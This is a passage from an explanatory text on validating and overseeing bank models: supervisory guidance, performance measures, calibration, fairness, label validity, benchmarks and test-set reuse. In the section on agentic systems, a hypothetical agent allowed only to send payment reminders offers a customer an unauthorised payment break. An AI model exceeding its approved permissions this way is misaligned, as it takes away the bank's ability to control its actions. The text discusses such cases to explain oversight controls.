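Finally, the reviewer records which loan officer raised the question, which version of the network was tested and which loans were used. The record also includes the limits, the date the committee set them, the results for both models, the decision and who made it. If a manager quietly switches self-employed applicants to the network six months later, an auditor can use the record to see that this reverses the earlier decision, and can ask who approved it.

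### Validators depend on the developers' data and on the bank

One could object that the reviewer in this example was not very independent, because the developers supplied the 15,000 loans and the bank pays the reviewer's salary.

The problem with the data could hide a reason to restrict the network. Suppose the bank had sold 100 of the 360 defaulted self-employed loans to a debt collector early on, and the developers' file listed them as closed without a default. The reviewer would count only 260 defaults. The ratio would be 1.44, just under the limit for restricting the network, and the loss of £0.30 million would look like a profit of £0.20 million. Comparing the network with the old model might not expose the error, because the same file would also leave out some of the old model's defaults.

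The reviewer can guard against this by checking some of the data at its source. The file would list as repaid 1,240 of the loans to self-employed borrowers that the network accepted, and 100 of those entries would be false. If the reviewer picked 50 of the 1,240 at random and traced the payments in the bank's ledger, they would have a better than 98% chance of finding at least one false entry. So the reviewer doesn't need to rebuild the whole dataset, but does need the employer to provide access to the ledger and time to use it.

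In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC argued that people have stronger incentives to challenge a model when the bank separates them from its development, and when pay and company culture support the challenge. The 2026 guidance gives these arrangements less weight. Under it, validation quality depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, calls this a notable shift from the earlier treatment of reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. The agencies still mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups.

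The change has some merit. A separate department that doesn't understand neural networks can write a long report and miss the problem with self-employed borrowers, while a colleague of the developers might spot it in an afternoon. But outsiders can check whether the reviewer reports to the head of lending far more easily than they can judge whether the review was rigorous. Separation also removes one common cause of bad reviews, though it doesn't guarantee good ones. A bank that gives it up should replace it with another safeguard, such as a second reviewer from outside.

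How much independence matters also depends on who is harmed by the model's mistakes. The network's fault cost the bank money, so even a bank that cared only about profit would want to know about it. Suppose the network had refused 300 self-employed people who would have repaid. The bank would have lost up to £300,000 in profit, but no defaults would have revealed the mistake, and the people refused would have borne much of the harm. A reviewer who raised this problem would get less support inside the bank.

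The new guidance does little to help that reviewer. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from incorrect or misused models, including damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 definition narrows this to adverse financial consequences. Other laws, including those on fair lending, protect applicants, but a bank that follows the definition closely will look hardest for errors that cost it money.

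### What supervisors can enforce

If people inside the bank won't act on a bad result, a regulator might make them. In the United States, this check has weakened. The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

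The rules for formal criticism have also changed. An examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it. Since 2 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), examiners at the OCC and the FDIC can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. A possible future violation is not enough on its own. For a large bank, a loss of £0.30 million on self-employed borrowers would be very unlikely to meet the financial test, so correcting the network would depend on the bank's own staff.

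Some people think this has gone too far. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the three agencies to rescind policies that curb examiners' enforcement powers. She was mainly concerned about cyber threats. Risk managers also warned that the US was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*). Internal auditors have the same employer as the validators they check.

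The case for the lighter approach is that the old one produced a lot of paperwork. Orrick notes that industry feedback and recent OCC comments suggested that the 2011 guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, particularly at small banks. A small bank that spends money revalidating a harmless spreadsheet every year has less left for its loan model. That is a good reason to let banks concentrate on their riskiest models, but little reason to limit what examiners can do when one of those models is bad.

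The British rules put more emphasis on who must act. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023). They took effect on 17 May 2024 (PRA, *PS6/23*, 2023) and apply to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Since 16 April 2026, the PRA has also expected these firms to assess how they manage their stress-test models against the same principles (PRA, *LIAF01/26*, 2026).

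One of the five principles is independent validation. KPMG (2023), summarising the policy, says that whoever approves a model should make sure the firm acts on the validators' recommendations. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) adds that firms must make an appropriate senior manager responsible for the overall framework, and that the principles extend to machine learning. In the loan example, the reviewer's finding would therefore go to someone whose job includes dealing with it. This doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it reduces the chance that a bad result goes unaddressed because each department leaves it to another.

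### Systems that write and act

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces things like text and code, or agentic AI, which takes actions with limited supervision. The agencies excluded them because both are new and changing quickly, and left banks to rely on their general risk management for these systems.

The guidance doesn't define either term, so the boundary between them is unclear. The loan model falls on the near side because it only produces a score. The late-payment system, which decides by itself whether to text or phone a customer, could arguably fall on either side.

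In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the excluded systems. The name is misleading because the agency, following a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" for technologies previously called AI, including quite ordinary ones. The framework is for examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Its 16 components cover subjects such as permitted use, human oversight, testing and vendors. It bases the strength of controls on the damage a system could do, regardless of how sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

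The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Crowell & Moring list real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below. A generative system that decided on Priya's application by itself would probably belong in the top tier, while one that wrote an assessment that strongly influenced an underwriter would be closer to the second.

For such systems the OCC relies more heavily on people who watch or approve individual actions. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and capacity. The first three are close to the requirements for effective challenge. Capacity is a useful addition,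 because an employee who has to approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably end up approving them without proper review.

A generative system is also harder to test than the finished loan model, because it may give different answers to the same question and a vendor may change it without the bank noticing. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, for this reason, the OCC thinks validation at a single point in time may not be enough. Banks can ask for contracts that require vendors to give advance notice of such changes. The agencies are also rewriting their guidance on outside suppliers, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, and the proposed version would again be unenforceable.

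Average performance can also hide rare but serious failures. An agent that handles 9,999 out of 10,000 customer requests correctly has a success rate of 99.99%, even if its one error empties a customer's savings account. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm.

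Besides results, the OCC considers whether a system stays within its approved purpose. Examiners may treat a breach as a failure of control even when the action looks reasonable. Suppose the bank allows an agent to send payment reminders, and the agent offers a struggling customer a month's break from payments. The customer recovers and repays everything. Outcomes analysis would count this as a success, but the bank's limits didn't stop the agent, and its next unauthorised offer may be a bad one. Staff can catch the breach by comparing the agent's log with its list of permissions, without having to read the model.

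An organisation also needs a way to stop the model. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators have been asking banks how they would shut down autonomous systems. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists kill switches, limits on how fast an agent can act, and tested fallback procedures among the framework's controls. Limiting an agent's speed reduces the number of errors it can make before staff stop it. If an agent makes 50 wrong payments a minute and staff take 20 minutes to notice and switch it off, the bank has 1,000 payments to recover. A limit of five payments a minute would reduce that to 100.

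## What a performance measure says and leaves out

A performance measure is a number that summarises how well a model's outputs match what people wanted from it. Indirect oversight works only if the measure captures what the organisation wants. The same model can score very well on one measure and very poorly on another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 measures for yes-or-no outcomes alone and warns against using 15 of them.

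### Right and wrong decisions

Suppose the bank also made 10,000 smaller loans, and only 200 of the borrowers defaulted. Staff run a new model on the original applications to see whom it would have refused. It flags 500 borrowers, of whom 140 had defaulted. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible results.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 (true positives) | 360 (false positives) | 500 |
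| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives) | 9,440 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all cases = (140 + 9,440) / 10,000 = 95.8%

If 9,800 of 10,000 borrowers repaid, a rule that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate but would miss every default. The rarer an outcome is, the higher the accuracy of a rule that never predicts it. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives doctors the same warning about screening for rare conditions.

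Precision is the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted, and recall is the share of defaulters whom the model flagged:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 140 / 500 = 28%

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 140 / 200 = 70%

A loan officer reviewing a flagged application needs the precision, because it gives the chance that this applicant would default. Recall is the share of eventual defaulters whom the model flags, and the officer doesn't yet know whether this applicant is one of them. Neither measure is much use alone. For example, the bank could get a recall of 100% by refusing everyone.

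### Costs and thresholds

None of these measures takes account of money. Suppose a missed default costs the bank £5,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it £300 in lost profit. Then:

cost = false negatives × 5,000 + false positives × 300 = 60 × 5,000 + 360 × 300 = £408,000

The model's expected cost is £40.80 per application, or £408,000 across the 10,000 loans. Flagging nobody would cost 200 × £5,000, or £1,000,000. The model therefore saves the bank £592,000 despite its lower accuracy.

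The results also depend on the threshold. The 500 flagged borrowers are those with a predicted risk above 5.7%, but staff could choose a different threshold.

| Flag if risk is above | Loans flagged | Defaults caught | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (flag nobody) | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | – | 0% | £1,000,000 |
| 30% | 150 | 90 | 98.3% | 60% | 45% | £568,000 |
| 5.7% | 500 | 140 | 95.8% | 28% | 70% | £408,000 |
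| 3% | 1,000 | 165 | 91.3% | 16.5% | 82.5% | £425,500 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 180 | 81.6% | 9% | 90% | £646,000 |
| (flag everybody) | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2% | 100% | £2,940,000 |

A manager who went by accuracy would choose the 30% threshold, and the bank would lose £160,000 more than it does at 5.7%.

The 5.7% figure is the break-even risk, worked out from the costs as for the bank's other loans (300 ÷ 5,300). In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that, if the predicted risks are right, the best threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. They also show that ranking models by accuracy amounts to assuming that both errors cost the same, which is rarely true of loans or medical tests. Yet they used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three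 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at the two that were not about health.

Banks don't always know their costs. If a default costs £10,000, flagging 1,000 borrowers becomes cheaper than flagging 500 (£600,500 against £708,000). For this situation Flores and colleagues recommend measures that average over many thresholds, such as the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (predicted risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan

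The ordinary Brier score covers every threshold from 0 to 100%, including many that no lender would consider. Flores and colleagues therefore derive a version that covers only a plausible range. If the bank thinks a default costs between £4,000 and £10,000, the range would be about 3% to 7%.

So far, both costs are the bank's own. Suppose each wrongly refused applicant goes to a more expensive lender and pays £700 more in interest. If the bank counts that too, a wrong refusal costs £1,000, and flagging 150 borrowers (a total cost of £610,000) is better than flagging 500 (£660,000). Defaults also hurt borrowers, and counting that harm would favour flagging more of them. The calculation works with any costs, so somebody has to decide whose losses to include.

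### Ranking and calibration

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks people. The curve plots recall against the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + half the tied pairs) / (defaulters × borrowers who repaid)

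The example has 200 × 9,800 = 1.96 million such pairs. If borrowers between the same two thresholds in the table count as tied, the AUC is 0.92. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that AUC would stay the same if someone divided every predicted risk by 100. In the loan example, nobody's predicted risk would then be above 1%. A bank using the 5.7% threshold would lend to everyone and lose £1,000,000, although the model's AUC would still be 0.92.

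A check of calibration would expose this immediately. A model is calibrated if, among borrowers with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% default, and likewise for every other level of risk. The simplest check is the ratio that the reviewer used earlier for self-employed borrowers:

observed-to-expected ratio = observed defaults / sum of the predicted risks

Suppose the original predictions add up to 200 defaults, which gives a ratio of 1. Dividing each prediction by 100 reduces the total to 2 and raises the ratio to 100.

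A ratio of 1 can still hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 8% for one group of 1,000 borrowers and 2% for another, and 50 people default in each. The model expected 100 defaults and there were 100. But both predictions were wrong by three percentage points, and the bank refused the first group although lending to it would have made a profit of £35,000. A reviewer can catch this by comparing predictions with outcomes at each level of risk and averaging the gaps:

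expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of borrowers in the group × |average predicted risk − observed default rate|)

Here that is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3, or 3 percentage points.

Real models have this problem too. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, its accuracy got worse, so someone who judged the model by accuracy would have rejected the better probabilities. The corrected model found more of the cancers but also gave more false alarms. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, whereas doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the risk is above 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated.

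### Groups hidden by the average

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 borrowers have short credit records because they are young or new to the country. The totals are the same as before.

| | Long credit record | Short credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 160 | 40 |
| Flagged | 440 | 60 |
| Defaults caught | 130 | 10 |
| Recall | 81% | 25% |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged | 3.5% | 5.2% |
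| Cost per loan | £27 | £165 |

The overall recall of 70% does not show that the model misses three-quarters of the defaults among people with short records. The model also refuses a larger share of the people in this group who would have repaid, so both the bank and the applicants do worse. With only 40 defaults in the group, the exact recall is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

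A bank that wants to treat groups equally must decide what should be equal. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* lists several common standards. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, and equalized odds requires the same false positive rate as well.

These standards can conflict. Imagine two groups of 1,000 borrowers, with 20 defaults in one and 40 in the other, and a model with 70% recall and 28% precision in both. In the first group it flags 50 people and is wrong about 36, or 3.7% of those who would repay. In the second it flags 100 and is wrong about 72, or 7.5%. Borrowers who would repay are about twice as likely to be refused in the second group, and no model can close this gap while keeping precision and recall equal across the groups. *Causal Reasoning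 for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) reports a more general proof that calibration and equalized odds can't both hold, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups with the same default rate.

### The objective, the measure and the purpose

The training algorithm's objective was the loss, not any of the measures above. Accuracy would make a poor training objective because small changes to the weights usually leave it unchanged. In the earlier example, the first training step reduced the loss for borrower A, but with a 20% threshold the bank would have refused A both before and after the step. Neither accuracy nor cost would have changed, so the algorithm could not have used either to find the right direction for the step.

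*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) points out that a performance measure doesn't have to match the training objective. But improving one may not improve the other. For example, more training might reduce the training loss by separating very safe borrowers from extremely safe ones. The bank lends to both, so its costs would stay at £408,000.

The measure also differs from the bank's purpose, which might be to lend profitably to people who can afford to repay. If the bank starts seizing borrowers' cars sooner and recovers £2,000 more from each default, the cost of the model's errors will fall from £408,000 to £288,000, but the same 60 people will still have received loans they couldn't repay.

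### What "defaulted within 12 months" measures

Every figure so far relies on the bank's label for a bad loan, "defaulted within 12 months". If the label is a poor stand-in for what the bank cares about, predicting it better may not help. Psychologists faced this problem long ago because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly, and they developed the idea of construct validity to address it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for AI tests as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure.

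*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates four levels. For the loan, the background concept is the loose idea of being able to afford it. The systematised concept is a precise version, such as making every payment for three years without borrowing elsewhere or going short of essentials. The instrument is the program that searches the bank's ledger for accounts at least 90 days behind within a year. The measurements are the ones and zeros it produces. Much of the meaning is lost between the systematised concept and the instrument, which covers only one year and doesn't check whether the borrower borrowed elsewhere or went short of essentials.

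*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the usual kinds of evidence, and Freiesleben and Zezulka add a check on consequences. A reviewer could use them like this:

| Kind of validity | Question about the 12-month label |
|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover the whole concept? It misses later defaults and people who repay by skipping rent. |
| Predictive | On older loans, does it forecast who had defaulted after three years? |
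| Convergent | Does it agree with other signs of trouble, such as requests for debt advice? |
| Discriminant | Is it unrelated to things it shouldn't measure, such as which branch handled the loan? |
| Consequential | Do decisions based on it serve the bank's purpose? |

The branch question matters because staff affect who ends up with a default on their record. Suppose two branches each have 1,000 borrowers, 40 of them in serious difficulty. One branch gives payment breaks to 25 of the 40, and the other to only 5. Borrowers on a break don't count as defaulters, so the ledger has 15 defaults at the first branch and 35 at the second. A model that uses the branch as an input will estimate default risks of 1.5% and 3.5%, although the borrowers were equally likely to get into difficulty. It will look perfectly calibrated at both branches because the calibration test uses the same default labels.

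The last step in Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. The bank can say that its model identifies people likely to fall 90 days behind within a year, given how its branches currently hand out payment breaks. It shouldn't make the more impressive claim that the model identifies people who can't afford a loan, because that is much harder to defend.

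People usually choose labels like this for practical reasons. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who mostly made do with the data they had. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, easy to predict, usable elsewhere and affordable. If a target was too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. A bank has a practical reason to choose 12 months, since a three-year label would mean waiting two more years for results.

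Changing the target is often sensible, but replacing a hard target with an easier one raises measured performance even if the model has become less useful. A reviewer should therefore ask which labels the developers tried first and why they gave them up.

### When health costs stood in for health need

A well-known example of a poorly chosen label comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

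The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, including the algorithm's scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference disappeared. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

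The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a check of calibration on cost would have shown almost no problem. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that barriers to getting care, lower trust and discrimination all contributed. Because the hospital had spent less on equally sick Black patients, the algorithm's accurate cost predictions understated their need for care relative to White patients.

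To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels and tested them on the third of the data they had kept out of training. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model's group, but it had 14.8% of the chronic conditions that flared up, compared with 10.5%.

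Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but this barely raised the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, while choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. Although nobody had to understand the algorithm's internal rule, the researchers needed records of patients' health that the algorithm's performance measure left out.

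*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a more recent review of the case, stresses that the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data largely remove the concern about relying on a single centre, but other companies' algorithms could differ.

Since 2019, researchers have turned this kind of investigation into a more routine check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method that compares possible labels to find the one that distorts a group's results least. On the health-cost problem, it needed 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same problem to study which inputs a model should have when its label is biased. An extra input, such as the number of visits to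 specialists, might make the model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

### Do AI benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Developers of language models face a harder version of the labelling problem, because they want to measure things like reasoning and harmlessness. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

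Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 such benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some benchmarks borrowed questions from exams taken without a calculator. These exams use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score may not carry over to problems with harder numbers.

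The review shows that people often can't tell whether a benchmark is valid. *The Benchmark Trap* goes further, concluding from this kind of evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading". But a benchmark published without evidence of validity may still be valid, just as the bank's 12-month label might turn out to predict three-year defaults very well.

Comparing benchmarks with one another can show more about what they measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks, including safety tests. If two reasoning tests rank the same models very differently, at least one probably measures something other than reasoning. If a safety test ranks models exactly as a general knowledge test does, a high safety score may mean only that the model is capable.

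Cleaning up a benchmark doesn't solve this problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that leaked questions and wrong answer keys make benchmarks less reliable, but that users want a reliable estimate of a capability. Similarly, the bank could correct every error in its record of 12-month defaults and still learn little from it about who could afford their loans.

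A test can also measure the right thing and still be a bad guide to decisions. WeatherBench compares weather-forecasting models. Freiesleben and Zezulka rate its content highly because meteorologists chose its variables and measures carefully. But its standard measures often penalise missed storms too lightly. A model can score well with smooth, cautious forecasts, which are of little use to someone deciding whether to issue a storm warning.

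### Is it dangerous to rely on metrics at all?

Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that even well-chosen measures are a problem, because every metric is a proxy for what people care about and proxies tend to fail when heavily optimised. Most AI works by optimising a metric heavily, so its main strength is also a hazard. Relying on metrics also favours whatever is quick to measure over things like trust that take years to build.

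Their evidence comes largely from organisations. The American bank Wells Fargo treated selling several products to each customer as a sign of a good long-term relationship. It pressured staff so heavily to raise this number that they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. When English emergency departments had a four-hour target, official figures showed that they met it for 90% of patients, but only 69% of patients surveyed said it had been met for them.

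These cases show that a number can become useless once people's jobs depend on it. They are weaker evidence against using a measure to check a finished model, since a loan model with fixed weights can't change its behavior when tested. Its developers can still respond to the test if their bonuses depend on the result. *Building less-flawed metrics* raises many of the same concerns but also credits measurement with improvements in business, medicine and education.

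Thomas and Uminsky recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving those whom the system affects most. Several measures are harder to game than one, but adding measures helps only if they can fail in different ways. Accuracy, precision, recall, AUC and calibration all use the same label, so a bank that reported all five would still miss a fault in the label "defaulted within 12 months". In the healthcare case, one measure of illness would have been more useful than ten measures of how well the algorithm predicted cost.

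More measures also give developers more chances to find one that makes their model look good. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing its main measure and action limits before anyone sees the results, as the reviewer did for self-employed borrowers.

The people affected can report harms that the bank's records don't contain. Suppose the bank surveys 500 borrowers who repaid their loans, and 60 (12%) say they skipped rent to do it. That is six times the default rate, but every measure in the 10,000-loan example would count those loans as successes. The bank could then add hardship as a second measure with its own action limit. If it doesn't act on the survey, the model will keep approving loans that people can't afford.

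## Testing on data the model has not seen

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on "one simple trick". Developers split their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the training set, and compare their models on the test set. Anyone who checks a model by its results relies on this trick. The bank wants to know how its model will do on next year's applicants, but it can only test the model on old loans, whose outcomes it knows. Those loans are a good guide only if developers did not use them to develop the model and the new applicants resemble the old ones.

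### Why training accuracy misleads

A model could store the outcomes of all 70,000 loans in the training set, look up the answer for any of those loans, and predict repayment for every other loan. Its training accuracy would be 100%, but it would miss every default among new applicants.

Overfitting is a less extreme version of this. A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training cases that don't recur in others. Suppose a decision tree groups together nine plumbers who borrowed between £4,000 and £4,200, all of whom repaid. If each had a 15% risk of default, all nine would still repay 23% of the time. A search through thousands of groups this small will turn up hundreds with no defaults, most of them by luck.

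Neural networks can memorise almost as well as the lookup table. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained networks on the test data as a check, and every network scored 100% on two image benchmarks. On one of these, a simplified digit-recognition task, the same kinds of network averaged only 54% to 65% on cases they hadn't trained on.

### How many cases a test needs

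Suppose the bank opens the file of held-out loans only after it finishes its model. The model's true error rate is the share of all such loans, past and future, that it would get wrong. The held-out loans are a random sample of these, so the model's error rate on them estimates its true error rate, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. Training can't have fitted the model to the peculiarities of loans it never used.

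Hoeffding's bound limits how far off the poll can be. If n is the number of test cases and ε is the margin of error, then:

P(|observed error rate − true error rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To be 95% confident, the bank needs the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. Solving for n with a margin of one percentage point gives:

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The bank's 15,000 test loans therefore guarantee a margin of about 1.1 points.

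The formula doesn't include the number of parameters or the number of future customers, so a network with a billion parameters needs no more test cases than the model with three. This is the main reason an organisation can measure the error rate of a model it can't read.

If the bank wants to test k models at once, it needs all k estimates to be right. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so with 1,000 models each may have only a 0.005% chance of being off by more than a point. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use the same reasoning, which gives:

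n = ln(2k / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 53,000 for k = 1,000

So testing a thousand models takes less than three times as much data as testing one, but only if the developers finalized all thousand before the test.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it has to work for any error rate. If the true rate is around 5%, the usual approximation needs only about 1,800 cases for the same margin. Some measures, however, use only a fraction of the test set. The model for smaller loans had a recall of 70%, but this was measured only on the 200 of the 10,000 borrowers who had defaulted. For 200 cases the bound gives a margin of almost ten points, so the true recall could be from about 60% to 80%.

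### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so rare that a test may not find any. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Suppose the bank tests a customer-service agent on 10,000 simulated requests, and it never empties anybody's account. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent handling a million requests a year would empty 300 accounts. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the bank would need three million trials without a failure, and the simulated requests would have to resemble the real ones.

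### How repeated use breaks the guarantee

Developers usually test a model, change it in response to the score, and test it again. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the score on held-out data is an accurate estimate of the model's performance only if the model is independent of those data, and that changing the model because of its score makes it depend on them.

An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a competition asks teams to predict 1,000 coin tosses that the organisers keep secret. Nobody can truly do better than 50%. One team does the following:

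1. It submits 100 sets of random guesses and notes the scores, which are typically a point or so away from 50%.
2. It reverses every guess in the sets that scored below 50%, so that the sets now score about 51.3% on average.
3. For each toss, it takes the majority vote of the 100 sets and submits the result.

The final submission, a majority vote, will score about 60% on the test, but it would be right half the time on new tosses. If the team had fixed 101 submissions in advance, Hoeffding's bound would have put all their scores within about 6.4 points of 50%. The majority vote can exceed that limit because the team used the test scores to build it. With 1,000 sets of guesses, the vote would score about 79%.

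The team looked only at whether each set scored above or below 50%. For 100 sets, these results have 2^100 possible combinations, and each would have led to a different final submission. The bound still works if it covers all of these combinations, but a margin of one point then requires about 365,000 cases instead of 18,400.

This can happen without developers cheating. Someone at the bank who tries 100 small changes and keeps those that raise the test score is doing much the same thing, though some of the changes will be real improvements. The reviewer's earlier estimate of £8.12 million from using both loan models had a mild form of the same problem.

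### Two ways to reuse a test set

The simplest remedy is to use new data for every test, but labelled data can be expensive or slow to arrive. The reusable holdout lets developers test repeatedly on the same data without seeing it or their exact scores on it. They send their questions to an algorithm that reveals very little about any single case. A common version compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the developers learn only that they haven't overfitted much. If the two are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added.

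This relies on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. If no single loan affects the answers much, developers can't fit their model to the peculiarities of particular loans. The protection eventually runs out, but Hardt reports that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of cases in the holdout, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many uses.

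*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a method for competitions. Participants mainly need to know the best score so far, so the method releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Suppose the lowest error rate is 4.2% and the margin is half a percentage point. Submissions with error rates of 4.0% and 30% both get the answer "4.2%", while a submission at 3.6% becomes the new best.

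This would badly hamper the team with the coin tosses, because only about five of its 100 sets of random guesses would set a new record even without a margin, and the team would learn little about the other 95. With the Ladder, the amount of test data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does when the models are fixed in advance.

Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version in which the developer learns only whether a model improved on the best so far. With 5,000 test cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their basic bound gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The margin grows because about 14 million possible sequences of answers end in a seventh improvement.

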